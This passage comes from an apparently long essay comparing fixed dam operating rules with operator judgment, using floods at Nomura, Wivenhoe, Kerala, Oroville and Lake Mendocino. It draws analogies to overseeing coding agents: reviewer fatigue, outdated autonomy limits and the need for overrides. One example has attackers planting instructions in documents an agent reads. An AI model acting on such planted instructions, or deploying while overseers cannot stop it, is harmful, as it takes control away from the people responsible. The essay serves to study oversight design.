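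Under the old rule, the town would very likely have flooded anyway, though perhaps less deeply. 四国地方整備局's *前回の指摘事項への回答* (2018), a presentation by the land ministry's Shikoku office, which manages the dams, reports a simulation in which both dams would still have needed emergency releases under that rule. Nomura's outflow would have peaked at 1,603 cubic meters per second, 17% below the peak inflow but far above the 1,000 that the old rule was designed to allow. However, the ministry was examining its own conduct, and it assumed only 3.5 million cubic meters of flood space at Nomura. Operators actually had 6.0 million, so the old rule would presumably have performed better than the simulation shows.

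### One flood or all of them

Residents along the Hiji sued the national and local governments, arguing that both the operating procedures and the evacuation information had been deficient. On March 18, 2026, the Matsuyama District Court rejected the claim by 31 residents for about 538 million yen. They planned to appeal, according to Jiji Press.

Particle News' *Matsuyama court dismisses suit over 2018 Ehime dam emergency releases*, a short news summary, reports that the court found the 1996 rules were tailored to the river basin. The court also found that operators had no duty to depart from them because the flood was so rare, a once-in-145-to-285-years event. It said the towns' evacuation measures could have been better but weren't "manifestly unreasonable". If the summary is accurate, the decision gives operators a strong reason to follow the rules in a disaster. It doesn't settle whether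 the rules were good, because a lawful rule can still be worse than another the authorities could have chosen.

The best defense of the 1996 rule is that people should judge it by all the floods it affects, including the smaller ones that never made the national news. Nomura is also an unusually bad case. Sumi and colleagues report that only eight of the 213 dams that took part in flood control during the July 2018 storms had to make emergency releases.

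Engineers can test this defense by calculating expected annual damage. They multiply the damage from each size of flood by its probability in a given year, then add up the results. Suppose, using invented damage figures, that a rule prevents 1 billion yen of damage in a flood that happens every five years but adds 30 billion in an extreme one. The rule saves 200 million yen a year on the smaller floods. At one end of the court's range, the extreme flood comes once in 145 years, so the rule adds about 207 million a year in damage and isn't worth it. At the other end, the flood comes once in 285 years, so the rule adds only about 105 million a year and is worthwhile.

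In *Research on the Operation Rule of Kanogawa Dam*, Funahashi and Oki (2019) made this calculation for the dam downstream of Nomura, using damage from past floods and a statistical distribution of extreme inflows. Kanogawa's old rule produced lower expected annual damage than the new one. When they varied the rule, the best version was aimed at reducing damage from extremely large floods. So the defense is right about how to judge a rule, but Kanogawa's new rule seems to fail that test. The result depends on how often very large floods occur, which nobody can measure well from a few decades of records. The same calculation made in 1996, before the 2018 flood, might have given a different answer.

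Funahashi and Oki also tried switching between rules according to the predicted size of the flood. This reduced damage, but only to about the same level as the fixed rule designed for large floods. Choosing a better fixed rule would therefore have achieved most of the improvement, which suggests that a rule that uses forecasts does not necessarily beat a fixed one.

The authorities have since revised Kanogawa's rule and plan to change it again. 四国地方整備局's *鹿野川ダム操作規則 対比表* compares the April 2020 rule, which classifies an inflow of 600 cubic meters per second as a flood, with a draft that raises this to 1,000 once emergency work on the river is complete. A channel that can carry more water lets operators save their flood space for later.

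### Releasing water before the storm

Japan also changed its national policy. In September 2018 the land ministry (MLIT) set up an expert panel, chaired by Sumi, which recommended that dams release more water before storms. One difficulty was who would make the decisions. MLIT's *第１回検討会の意見を踏まえた補足説明資料*, a document for the panel, records the opinion that forecast-based operation shouldn't demand critical judgments from the staff at a dam. This is a fairly strong argument for rules, since an operator has little time to weigh a doubtful forecast against a town's water supply.

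The policy the government adopted in 2020 is a forecast-informed rule. Japan Commission on Large Dams' *Japan Incorporates Climate Change Effects into River and Dam Planning* describes how it works. The owners of the dams in a river basin, including power companies and irrigation organizations, sign an agreement with the river's managers. The agreement sets a rainfall threshold above which flooding downstream is likely. The ministry takes rainfall estimates from two weather models, one forecasting 84 hours ahead and the other 39, and compares the larger estimate with the threshold. If that estimate reaches the threshold, dam operators lower the reservoirs below the normal water-supply level. In September 2020, operators did this together at four dams on the Nakagawa River.

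Using the larger estimate makes operators less likely to miss a flood but more likely to release water for a storm that turns out to be small. Farmers and power companies bear the loss, so the policy includes compensation when an early release harms water supply or hydropower. The Corps had no such compensation at Lake Mendocino in 2012, and water users absorbed the loss. Compensation probably also makes dam owners more willing to sign.

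The policy gives operators at Nomura 1.6 million cubic meters more flood space than they had in 2018. 四国地方整備局's *令和７年度 野村ダムモニタリング委員会 資料* (2025) lists 3.5 million cubic meters of ordinary flood space and another 4.11 million from early releases, for a total of 7.61 million. It also describes a new outlet that will let operators release more water when the lake is low. At the peak of the 2018 flood, with outflow at 1,000 cubic meters per second, the extra space would have filled in under half an hour. The space would help more in a flood that only slightly exceeded the plan, and half an hour could still matter to people trying to get out.

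### How the same failures could affect agents

Nomura's rule was designed for ordinary floods, and it gave better protection in them by using up space that operators needed in an extreme one. A company can use up its reviewers' attention in the same way. Suppose two engineers can properly check 60 of a coding agent's changes a day, and the company requires their approval for every change of more than ten lines. On an ordinary day they catch some small bugs. Before a big product launch, the agent submits 400 changes. The engineers are worn out by noon, and the one really dangerous change, to the customer database, arrives at three. They approve it without reading it, or the company suspends the approval rule to meet its deadline. In both cases the company loses the check when the risk is highest, much as Nomura lost its flood protection once outflow had to match inflow.

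The remedy may just be a different fixed rule that saves the engineers' time for changes that could do serious damage. More small bugs would then get through. Whether the new rule is worthwhile depends on how often serious cases occur, and companies have much less data on that than Funahashi and Oki had on floods.

Lake Mendocino's rule curve was out of date. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025), the Corps updated the manual twice for other reasons but left the flood control schedule unchanged for the dam's first 66 years. Meanwhile, water imports from the Eel River fell by more than half. The Indian state of Kerala also had an outdated rule curve, from 1983, when it flooded in 2018.

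A fixed limit on an agent's autonomy can become too strict or too loose within months. A company might require approval for a task because last year's model was bad at it, and never check whether the current model still is. Or it might let an agent change an internal reporting tool without approval because only five employees use it. If the sales team connects the tool to customers' records a year later, a mistake could expose thousands of people's data, even though neither the agent nor the rule has changed. A forecast based on the agent's past behavior could easily miss this risk. The company would be more likely to catch it by reviewing the rule at set intervals and whenever someone connects a tool to new data.

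The release in December 2012 was a different failure, because the rule didn't allow operators to act on current information, even though they could see that the next few days would be dry. Similarly, a company might make engineers approve every deployment during a week when the product is offline and no customer could be affected. This kind of waste should usually do less harm with agents than with dams, because the company can grant the autonomy a day later, while dam operators can't recover water they have released.

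A fixed rule that ignores new information is more dangerous when it grants autonomy than when it withholds it. Suppose a rule lets a coding agent deploy alone after 500 clean deployments. The agent completes its 500th on the morning when the security team discovers that attackers have been planting instructions in documents it reads. The agent can start deploying alone that afternoon. The security team has good reason to stop it, but no authority to do so unless the rule includes an override.

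## When does the judgment of operators cause harm?

An override would let the security team stop the agent. But people with the authority to decide case by case can also decide badly, especially when they are short of time and information. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, is probably the best-documented example. In January 2011, four engineers managed a huge flood there under a manual that left a lot to their judgment, and the river flooded many homes and businesses. Investigators and courts spent the next eleven years examining whether the engineers had managed it properly.

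### The manual at Wivenhoe

Wivenhoe Dam supplies drinking water and protects Brisbane from floods. Its water supply is full when the lake reaches an elevation of 67 meters. Between that level and 75.7 meters, operators have about 1.18 billion cubic meters of space for floodwater, according to *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (Ford and Gardner, 2021). At 75.7 meters, the first of three fuse plugs gives way. These are sections of embankment that engineers designed to wash out in an emergency, because water flowing over the main dam could destroy it. Nobody can control the flow once a fuse plug has washed out.

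The dam controls only about half of the river's catchment. Two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the river below it, so the engineers had to fit their releases around water they couldn't stop.

Jerrard (2012), in *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material provided*, sets out the manual then in force. It ranked the safety of the dam first, then the protection of urban areas, then rural life, with a full lake and riverside wildlife last. Engineers chose among four strategies (flows are in cubic meters per second):

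- W1, if they predicted that the lake would stay below 68.5 meters. The aim was to keep country bridges above water, with a flow of at most 1,900.
- W2, for a predicted level between 68.5 and 74 meters. This was a transition from protecting bridges to protecting the city. The river could carry at most 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill, two gauges downstream.
- W3, for the same range of lake levels. Protecting the city came first, and engineers tried to keep the river at Moggill below 4,000, the point at which urban damage was supposed to begin.
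- W4, if they predicted a level above 74 meters. The aim was to save the dam, and releases had no limit.

These thresholds were less fixed than they look, because they applied to predicted lake levels. The engineers made the predictions and were supposed to use the best available forecasts of rain and streamflow. The strategies also set maximum flows but no minimums. An engineer in W3 could release very little or bring the river up to 4,000, and still had to consider the bridges as a lower priority.

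The manual also contradicted itself. In its flowchart, the choice between W2 and W3 depended on whether the river would stay below 3,500 at Lowood and 4,000 at Moggill. Four pages later, the text on W2 added that the river shouldn't exceed its natural peak, meaning the peak it would reach without the dam's releases. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a case study of the flood, reports that on the morning of January 8 the engineers were releasing 940, while the natural peaks were only 530 at Lowood and 770 at Moggill. An engineer following the flowchart would have chosen W2, but to comply with the text as well would have had to either cut releases while the lake was rising, which made no sense, or skip W2.

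### January 8 to 11

The engineers had ended an earlier flood on January 2, closing the gates with the lake 10 centimeters above its full supply level. Forecasters expected less than 5 mm of rain in the next 24 hours. Heavier rain soon returned, and the engineers began releasing water again on the afternoon of January 7. Ford and Gardner describe what followed:

- Saturday, January 8. The lake passed 68.5 meters at about 8 a.m., six hours earlier than the previous evening's model run had predicted. The engineers raised releases to about 1,240 by early afternoon, which still kept the two highest bridges open.
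- Sunday, January 9. The morning forecast was for 40 to 60 mm of rain in 24 hours, and more than 140 mm fell. At an afternoon meeting the engineers decided to hold releases at about 1,400, expecting the lake to stay below 72.5 meters. That night, a model run that included forecast rain gave a peak of 75.11 meters, about 60 centimeters below the first fuse plug.
- Monday, January 10. Soon after midnight a manager at Brisbane's city council called to warn that damage would begin at 3,500, not 4,000. The engineers later stopped opening the gates any further for about five hours. Meanwhile, inflow reached 10,095.
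- Tuesday, January 11. The engineers moved to W4 at 8 a.m. A second and larger inflow peaked at 11,561 in the early afternoon. They raised releases to 7,464 by 7 p.m., and the lake stopped rising at 74.97 meters. Early on Wednesday the river at Moggill reached about 10,700.

According to Jerrard, the engineers testified that they rarely considered predicted rain when choosing a strategy, because they thought the weather bureau's forecasts were almost always unreliable. Sunday's forecast of 50 mm was wrong because it was too low, and ignoring it amounted to planning for no rain, which was even less accurate.

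### Six verdicts

The bodies that later reviewed the flood reached conclusions that seem to conflict, partly because they had different questions to answer:

| When | Who | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | The floods inquiry's hydrology consultant | How well did the dam reduce the flood? | Nearly as well as possible |
| March 2012 | The floods inquiry | Did the engineers follow the manual? | No, on January 8 and 9 |
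| August 2012 | The state's misconduct watchdog | Did their later accounts reveal a crime or misconduct? | No |
| November 2019 | Trial judge | Were the engineers negligent? | Yes |
| September 2021 | Appeal court | Was the dam's owner liable, under the standard for public authorities? | No |
| April 2022 | High Court of Australia | Should it hear a further appeal? | No |

The inquiry at first accepted the official report from the dam's owner, a public authority called Seqwater. According to that report, the engineers went straight from W1 to W3 on the morning of January 8. Four outside experts had reviewed the operation without questioning this account. Then a newspaper, The Australian, pointed to documents that were inconsistent with it, and the inquiry held ten more days of hearings.

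None of the logs and situation reports from that weekend mentioned W3. A log entry for Sunday afternoon put the dam at the top of W1 and the bottom of W2. Within days of the flood, the engineers had given three conflicting accounts of when they changed strategy, and the official report gave a fourth. The inquiry concluded that the report was a reconstruction. The engineer who drafted it had assumed that everyone followed the manual and worked out from that when they must have switched. The releases didn't show which strategy the engineers had used, because they were consistent with both W1 and W3. The engineers breached the manual by not consciously choosing a strategy.

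So the engineers may have broken the manual and still released sensible amounts of water, as the hydrology consultant's finding roughly implies. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* includes an estimate that Wivenhoe and a smaller dam upstream lowered the flood in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 meters. But "near optimal" is hard to reconcile with simulations from the later trial, in which a better sequence of releases would have cut the peak at Moggill from 10,700 to about 8,300.

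Crime and Misconduct Commission's *CMC finalises examination Wivenhoe Dam engineers conduct* explains that the engineers' clearance in August 2012 covered only how three of them had described their actions afterward, not how they had managed the gates. The commission was examining whether charges such as perjury were appropriate. Jerrard, a retired judge who advised the commission, thought the contradiction in the manual could explain the inconsistent accounts. An engineer using the manual's flowchart could honestly have believed he was in W2 until someone pointed out the conflicting text.

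The owner of a flooded sporting goods store brought the negligence case on behalf of about 6,870 others. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that the engineers hadn't used rain forecasts as the manual required and had put bridges ahead of the city. By January 11 they had to release large amounts of water to save the dam. The judge described their conduct as "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted," rather than mistakes made in the heat of the moment.

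The defendants also argued that the engineers had acted as respected professionals in their field would. The Supreme Court of New South Wales rejected this because accepted practice at dams everywhere depended on following the manual. The judge made Seqwater responsible for half the losses and divided the rest between the state of Queensland and SunWater, a state-owned contractor. Those two settled for 440 million Australian dollars, and Seqwater appealed.

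### What the appeal court decided

Seqwater won partly because the appeal judges applied a more lenient standard. Hearsay, a Queensland legal journal, quotes the four grades of conduct they distinguished. The first is the correct choice, and the second is an error of judgment that some people would have avoided. The third is conduct that a reasonable person taking proper precautions would have avoided, which is enough to make an ordinary defendant liable. The fourth is conduct so unreasonable that no public authority in the same position could properly think it reasonable. A public authority in Queensland is liable only for the fourth, so it can fall short of ordinary care and still win in court.

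The appeal judges also disagreed with the trial judge about how to predict the lake's level. He had held that engineers should calculate the highest level the lake would reach if they released no more water. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lake would reach 74.5 meters with the gates shut, but only 72 with releases the river could safely carry. His method would require the engineers to adopt W4 and put protecting the dam ahead of protecting the city, even though neither was in danger. The appeal judges saw no reason to ignore releases, the one thing the engineers controlled.

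This point affected much of the case. Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the flood victims, reports that without the no-release assumption, the appeal court found no breach in the engineers' failure to release more water from January 6 to 10. So lenient legal standards for public authorities were not the only reason Seqwater won.

The court rejected Seqwater's ground of appeal about forecasts, so the engineers apparently had to use them, but it gave the engineers latitude in what they concluded. By the evening of January 7 the forecasts supported a move to W2 or W3, but the judges didn't accept that every competent engineer would have made it. The trial judge had relied on a forecast that arrived only at 6 p.m., and that morning's forecast had been milder. The judges also thought it was reasonable to stop releasing drinking water on January 2, when the outlook was good.

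The appeal judges read the manual as "a practical document addressed to engineers, not lawyers." They thought it gave structure to the engineers' only power, which was to decide when to release water and how fast. *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by the Queensland government's lawyers at Crown Law, notes that the court also considered it relevant that the engineers had followed the senior engineer's strategy. This seems fair to the junior staff, who couldn't each run the dam their own way, but it also gives them little reason to object when they think the strategy is wrong.

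The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it didn't consider the case suitable for examining the Queensland law, so it never ruled on whether the appeal judges were right. The earlier settlement stands, according to Omni Bridgeway's *Wivenhoe Dam*, a page by the company that funded the lawsuit. The same four engineers' decisions therefore cost two defendants 440 million dollars and the third nothing in damages. The Japanese court also declined to blame the operators at Nomura, who had followed their rule, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't clearly favor either rules or judgment.

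### Judgment against an old rule in Kerala

The lawyers in Brisbane compared the engineers' decisions with those other engineers might have made, but the August 2018 floods in Kerala, in southern India, allow a direct comparison between operators and a fixed rule. CAG's *Performance Audit of 'Preparedness and response to floods in Kerala'*, a report by India's national auditor, covers two large reservoirs in the Periyar River basin. Idamalayar had no rule curve. Idukki's dated from 1983, and nobody had reviewed it before the floods.

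From August 14 to 18, operators at Idukki spilled 467.51 million cubic meters of water. That was about 16% less than the 558.19 million spilled in simulations that strictly followed the old rule curve.

This counts in favor of judgment, but only modestly. The curve was 35 years old, and the operators might not have done better than a current one. The comparison also uses total volumes, while flood damage depends heavily on how much water arrives at once. More water left Idukki than entered it on August 17, as it did at Idamalayar on August 16 and 17, so the reservoirs were adding to the flood on those days. The operators also had little information on which to base their judgment. The basin had six rain gauges, when Indian standards called for 32, and the national water agency had no flood forecasting stations in the state.

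Even excellent judgment that month would have left a severe flood. Sudheer, Bhallamudi and colleagues (2019), in *Role of dams on the floods of August 2018*, simulated the Periyar with different amounts of water in the reservoirs at the start of August. Their results for the peak flow at Neeleswaram, a gauge downstream, were:

| Scenario | Peak flow (cubic meters per second) |
|---|---|
| No dams | 11,990 |
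| Reservoirs 85% full, close to the real situation | 9,965 |
| Reservoirs 75% full | 8,340 |
| Reservoirs 50% or 25% full | About 7,900 |

The river there can carry only about 4,200 before it overflows. Emptying the reservoirs below half made almost no further difference because so much of the water came from areas without a reservoir. One nearly uncontrolled tributary contributed almost twice as much as the largest release from Idukki. The model overestimated the real peak of 8,800, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

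To empty the reservoirs early, operators would also have had to give up electricity based on an unreliable forecast. Sudheer and colleagues cite research in which Indian forecasts three to five days ahead predicted only 20% to 30% of heavy rainfall. The dams were meant for power and irrigation, and the policy was to keep them nearly full throughout the monsoon. If anyone judged badly, it may have been the people who kept that policy for decades rather than the operators in August.

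### One danger for another at Oroville

On February 7, 2017, the concrete chute of the main spillway broke apart at Oroville Dam in California, the tallest dam in the United States. The state's Department of Water Resources, which owns the dam, closed the gates to inspect the damage while the lake kept rising. Managers had to choose between using the broken spillway again and letting the lake flow over the emergency spillway, a never-used weir above a natural hillside.

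Independent Forensic Team (2018), a report on six days of decisions and the decades before them, describes a split among the staff. Operations staff and executives worried that sending more water down the main spillway would raise the debris-choked river and flood the power plant, which they expected to put the plant out of service for months. Geologists and dam safety engineers wanted to keep using the main spillway as much as was safe. They had checked the old geological records and found that much of the rock on the hillside below the weir was weak, although a 2005 department memo had described it as rock that wouldn't erode.

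As a compromise, managers tried to release just enough water to keep the lake below the weir. They based their plans on the average of the model's estimates and deliberately set aside its uncertainty, which left little room for more water than expected. On February 9 they decided to raise the flow gradually from 35,000 to 50,000 cubic feet per second, and the flow took about 11 hours to reach 45,000. The next evening they cut it from 65,000 to 55,000 and left it there for almost two days.

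The river beside the power plant was already falling when they made that cut. Several people involved were surprised when investigators later told them this. The lake went over the emergency spillway on February 11, and by the next day erosion was threatening the weir, according to FERC, the federal agency that regulates the dam. The authorities ordered an evacuation. Operators then lowered the lake through the broken spillway, which they had been trying to protect.

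The investigators put more weight on how the department was organized than on the hour-by-hour decisions, which they don't criticize given the pressure and the unknowns. No executive had overall responsibility for dam safety, and the chief dam safety engineer wasn't well placed to influence decisions in an emergency. The people who understood the hillside could only advise those who made the decision.

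### Separating the errors

Delay was the most obvious problem at Oroville, where each postponement meant that operators needed an even larger flow later. But not every delay matters. In the Brisbane case, the trial judge thought it unreasonable to stop opening the gates for five hours after the council's call. The appeal judges considered this a minor change, and they seem to be right. If the pause kept releases 500 cubic meters per second lower, as the council wanted, it left an extra 9 million cubic meters in the lake. That is less than 1% of the flood space, and the same amount arrived every 15 minutes at Monday's peak inflow.

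For agents, too, the harm caused by a delay depends on how fast the safety margin disappears. OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop its training run in September. A delay like that might be harmless if one agent is editing files on a test machine, but disastrous if thousands are attacking another company's servers.

Keeping the bridges open probably did more harm than the pause did. If the engineers had released an extra 1,000 cubic meters per second throughout Sunday, January 9, the last bridges would have gone under, but the river would probably have stayed below the level that damages the city because the tributaries were still low. By midnight the lake would have had room for another 86 million cubic meters, about 7% of the flood space. That room would have absorbed about two hours of Tuesday's peak inflow, which would have helped but would not have prevented the flood.

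People may protect the bridge because closing it is certain to cause trouble today, while the flood is only a possibility. Managers at Oroville had a similar reason to protect the power plant, since they had been told what losing it would mean but had no such estimate for the untested hillside. A head of engineering deciding whether to restore an approval step before a product launch is in much the same position. The launch will certainly be delayed and customers will notice, while the data leak that a reviewer might catch probably won't happen this week.

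An unclear manual causes a different kind of error, since even a careful reader can do the wrong thing. Writing the manual themselves didn't protect the engineers at Wivenhoe from this, and two courts later disagreed about what it meant by a predicted lake level. A company could easily make the same mistake. Its flowchart might let an agent deploy any change of under ten lines, while the policy's text excludes anything that affects logins, and nobody might notice until the agent submits a three-line change to the login page. *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)* suggests tabletop exercises, in which operators apply the manual to simulated floods. Similar exercises for agents would be cheap to run, and people would find some of the contradictions before they caused harm.

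The engineers' failure to record their strategy probably didn't raise the river, but it later led to a false official account, a second round of hearings and a referral for possible crimes. It also made the flood less useful to learn from, because nobody could say which strategy had produced the result. Companies that run agents could have the same problem even if they keep logs, because those logs normally show what an agent did but not why a manager let it do that without approval.

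### Judging decisions after the flood

Reviewers of the Wivenhoe flood know that a second, larger inflow came on Tuesday, but the engineers didn't know it was coming. Ford and Gardner quote the appeal judges as observing that on January 7, and for most of January 9, it wasn't clear that the city would flood. If the rain had stopped on Sunday night, the same releases would have looked prudent, and an engineer who had closed the bridges might have had to explain why. Courts rarely review decisions that turn out well, so the public record contains mainly the ones that turned out badly.

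It's also difficult to say how much harm a decision caused. In the simulations from the trial, the flow at Moggill would have peaked at about 5,800 even without any water from Wivenhoe, well above the 4,000 at which damage was expected to begin. Under the plaintiffs' best alternative, using information the engineers had at the time, it would still have reached 8,300. The appeal judges concluded that even if there had been negligence, only people whose property flooded because the flow went above 8,300 could have recovered their losses, since everyone else's would have flooded anyway.

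Oroville is easier to assess than Wivenhoe in one respect. Managers could have acted on the river level at the power plant, which was available when they cut the flow. The failure was that the people deciding either didn't receive it or weren't persuaded by it. At Wivenhoe, no one could have known on Sunday what Tuesday's inflow would be. An investigator can tell these cases apart only by finding out what people knew at the time, and the engineers' four chronologies show that memory is a poor source for that.

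A company could avoid some of this trouble by having managers write down, before granting an agent more autonomy, how likely they think a serious failure is and what evidence they have. After an accident, the company could see whether the manager overlooked something or was unlucky. It should keep the same records for decisions that went well, since a manager who took a foolish risk 50 times without an accident would otherwise look like a good judge of agents.

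## How do forecast-based releases work, and do they beat the rule curve?

The engineers at Wivenhoe had rain forecasts but largely had to decide for themselves how much weight to give them. Engineers at Sonoma Water, the county agency that manages Lake Mendocino's water supply, wrote a procedure called Ensemble Forecast Operations (EFO) that turns a forecast into a specific release. One of them, Chris Delaney, began it in 2015 as a personal research project, according to CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir* (2020), a notice from the research center at Scripps that helped develop EFO. In simulations, EFO stored far more water than the rule curve without making ordinary floods worse. The plan the Army Corps of Engineers eventually adopted is more cautious and leaves the decision to a person.

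### From a forecast to a release

Suppose a lake holds 90 units of water and its operators want to keep it from rising above 100. Ten equally plausible forecasts put the inflow over the next few days at 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 18. If the operators release nothing, the lake will end up between 92 and 108. It exceeds 100 in two of the ten forecasts, the ones with inflows of 12 and 18, so the risk is 20%.

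With a risk tolerance of 10%, the operators can accept one forecast in ten that ends above 100, so they release 2 units. The forecast with an inflow of 12 then ends at exactly 100, and only the one with an inflow of 18 ends above it. With a tolerance of zero, they would have to release 8 units. If every forecast were for an inflow of 10 or less, they wouldn't release anything.

Operators following a rule curve set at 70 would release 20 units whatever the forecast. The lake would then end up at these levels, assuming no further releases:

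| Inflow that arrives | Level after releasing 2 | Level after releasing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 72 |
| 8 | 96 | 78 |
| 18 | 106 | 88 |
| 35 (more than any forecast) | 123 | 105 |

The forecast-based release saves 18 units of water in every row. That water is valuable if little rain comes, but it leaves 18 units less room for a flood that nobody predicted. Operators would repeat the calculation each day and could release more if the forecast got worse, though only as fast as the river downstream could carry it.

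Delaney and Mendoza (2016), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations, Lake Mendocino Demonstration Project*, describe the full procedure, which works the same way with more forecasts and more days:

1. Take the 61 inflow forecasts for the next 15 days. Simulate the lake separately for each one, assuming that the dam releases no floodwater.
2. For each of the 15 days, count the share of simulations in which the lake is above 111,000 acre-feet, the rule curve's summer limit.
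3. Compare this share with the risk tolerance for that day. The tolerance is zero for the first six days, then rises to 30% on day 15.
4. If the risk is too high on any day, select enough of the simulations that go over and calculate the releases that would keep them under. Today's release is the one that brings the risk within the tolerance on all 15 days.

The next day, operators repeat the calculation with new forecasts. It makes sense for the tolerance to rise with lead time, because operators will have many more chances to respond to a storm two weeks away. They have few chances to respond to a storm three days away, so a single simulation out of 61 is enough to require a release.

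Operators can't always make the release the formula specifies. They still try not to add to flooding at Hopland, and they have to change the flow gradually because a sudden drop can strand young salmon on gravel bars.

Delaney and Mendoza use February 8, 1986, a few days before a large flood, as an example. In some of the simulations for that day, the lake stayed below the spillway, and in others it nearly reached the top of the dam or went over it. The risk exceeded the tolerance from day 6 onward. The release under the procedure was 1,936 cubic feet per second, or about 3,800 acre-feet a day.

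### Replaying 26 winters

Forecasters have issued these ensembles for the Russian River only since 2012. To test EFO on a longer record, the National Weather Service produced a hindcast, a set of forecasts made after the fact with a current model and the weather information from each past day. It covers more than 9,000 days from 1985 to 2010.

Delaney and colleagues used the hindcast to simulate three scenarios. Operators followed the rule curve in the first and EFO in the second. The third used EFO with perfect forecasts (the flows that actually occurred) to find the most that better forecasting could add.

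EFO raised median storage at the end of the water year by 36%, or about 20,000 acre-feet, compared with the rule curve. It did better in all but six of the wettest years. Perfect forecasts would have saved more water. At Hopland, EFO never increased flows that were above flood stage.

The flood of February 1986 shows how EFO could hold more water and still be better prepared for a storm. Early in the month the forecast was dry, so EFO kept the lake above the rule curve. When the forecast turned wet, EFO released water for a week and brought the lake below the curve before the storm arrived, without causing flooding downstream. In both simulations, the dam then cut its releases to protect Hopland, and the lake rose quickly. Under the rule curve, water went over the spillway and prolonged minor flooding downstream. Afterward, operators following the curve would have emptied the flood space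 again, whereas EFO kept the water because the forecast was dry.

These results have important limits. The simulated period doesn't include the December 1964 flood, the largest since the dam was built. The model used daily steps, although operators often make decisions several times a day. It also covered only the upper river, and Delaney and colleagues warn that EFO's releases might increase flood risk farther downstream.

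The choice of risk tolerance matters a great deal too. Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, tried more than a thousand versions of the tolerance curve and gave each a score:

score = (S + Q) × N

S measures how much water the lake held on May 10, on average, and Q measures how well the plan limited flood flows at Hopland. Both run from 0 to 1. N is 0 if the lake ever went over the spillway and 1 otherwise, so a single spill makes the whole score 0. The researchers included N because operators strongly dislike spills, even though the dam's designers expected one about every 50 years.

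They then checked whether a curve chosen on some years would work in others. They split the record in five ways, each time using 16 years to choose the best curve and 10 to test it. In four of the splits, the 1986 flood was among the years used for choosing, and the chosen curve had no spills in the test years. Those tests were easier because they didn't include the biggest flood. In the fifth split, the 1986 flood was in the test years. The chosen curve scored 1.69 out of 2 on the years used to choose it, partly by storing a lot of water, but in the test years the lake spilled and the curve scored zero.

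The researchers used all 26 years for the final version. This is sensible, but it left no other flood as large as the one in 1986 on which to test the result, and even that flood was less than a one-in-50-year event. CW3E reports that in this version EFO raised median storage on May 10 by 33% without markedly changing how often places downstream flooded.

A company could make the same mistake by basing an agent's risk tolerance on a year of logs with no serious accidents. The most permissive setting would look best because nothing in the logs would count against it.

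### Five plans and sixteen measures

The final assessment by Jasperse and colleagues extended the record to 2017. It also added eight artificial floods, which forecasters made by scaling up four real storms to sizes expected once in 200 years and once in 500. The researchers compared the rule curve with four forecast-based plans:

- Full EFO has no rule curve at all.
- Hybrid EFO follows the same formula but has a ceiling. In midwinter, operators can keep extra water only up to 80,050 acre-feet, which is 11,650 above the rule curve. They release anything over that as fast as is feasible.
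- Modified Hybrid EFO is the same except that the limit starts rising for spring on February 15 instead of March 1.
- The Five-Day Deterministic plan uses a single forecast of inflow instead of an ensemble. Operators normally follow a curve 11,000 acre-feet above the old one. They return to the old curve if the five-day forecast exceeds 15,000 acre-feet, and go 10,000 below it if the forecast exceeds 20,000.

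Under the five-day plan, operators don't go back to a higher curve until the forecast has fallen 3,000 acre-feet below the trigger, so they don't switch back and forth when the forecast hovers around 15,000.

The table combines results from the assessment with figures from HDR's *Water Control Plan (WCP) Alternative Analysis*, by the engineering firm that calculated the measures:

| Plan | Median storage on May 10, compared with the rule curve | Expected flood damage per year | Peak spill in a one-in-500-year flood (cubic feet per second) |
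|---|---|---|---|
| Rule curve | – | $15.2 million | 7,342 |
| Full EFO | +27% | $15.1 million | 5,260 |
| Hybrid EFO | +15% | $14.9 million | 3,278 |
| Modified Hybrid EFO | +20% | $14.9 million | 3,231 |
| Five-Day Deterministic | +18% | $15.2 million | 5,168 |

All four plans stored more water than the rule curve, and none raised total expected damage. But the damage figures are a weak test of the forecasts. Lake Mendocino and its larger neighbor, Lake Sonoma, together control only 15% of the drainage area above Guerneville, where most of the damage occurs. Most of the floodwater there never passes through a dam, so even a fairly bad plan might have barely changed the total.

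Spills from the lake itself are more informative. In four of the eight artificial floods, the lake spilled for longer under full EFO than under the rule curve. In the largest version of a 1995 storm, for example, it spilled for 22 hours under full EFO and seven under the rule curve. Under the Modified Hybrid, it never spilled for longer than under the rule curve, and in that storm it didn't spill at all. Full EFO probably led to longer spills because it keeps the lake much fuller in an ordinary winter, so operators have more water to release in the same few days when a huge storm approaches.

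The ceiling therefore reduced full EFO's water gain by about a quarter but improved protection in the worst floods. This may be the assessment's most useful result for anyone designing a similar policy, although it comes from artificial storms.

The project's committee had agreed on 16 measures for comparing the plans. Nine concerned floods, one concerned water supply, and two concerned the river flows that fish need. The other four covered a campground that high water cuts off, hydropower, erosion of the lake's banks, and the number of gate changes staff had to make. The Modified Hybrid ranked highest on floods, and full EFO ranked highest on water supply and fish. On the remaining four measures, even the old rule curve had a better average rank than the Modified Hybrid.

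The committee returned to the project's original aim, water supply, and asked which plans the Corps could realistically use. Adding up the ranks would have given water supply too little weight, since only one measure covered it and nine covered floods. Full EFO stored the most water, but the committee ruled it out for now as "beyond the limits of reservoir operator confidence." Of the other three plans, the Modified Hybrid did best on water supply. The committee estimated its annual benefits at $9.4 million, compared with $9.9 million for full EFO, so by the committee's own estimates the choice gave up little.

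### How the Corps extended its trust

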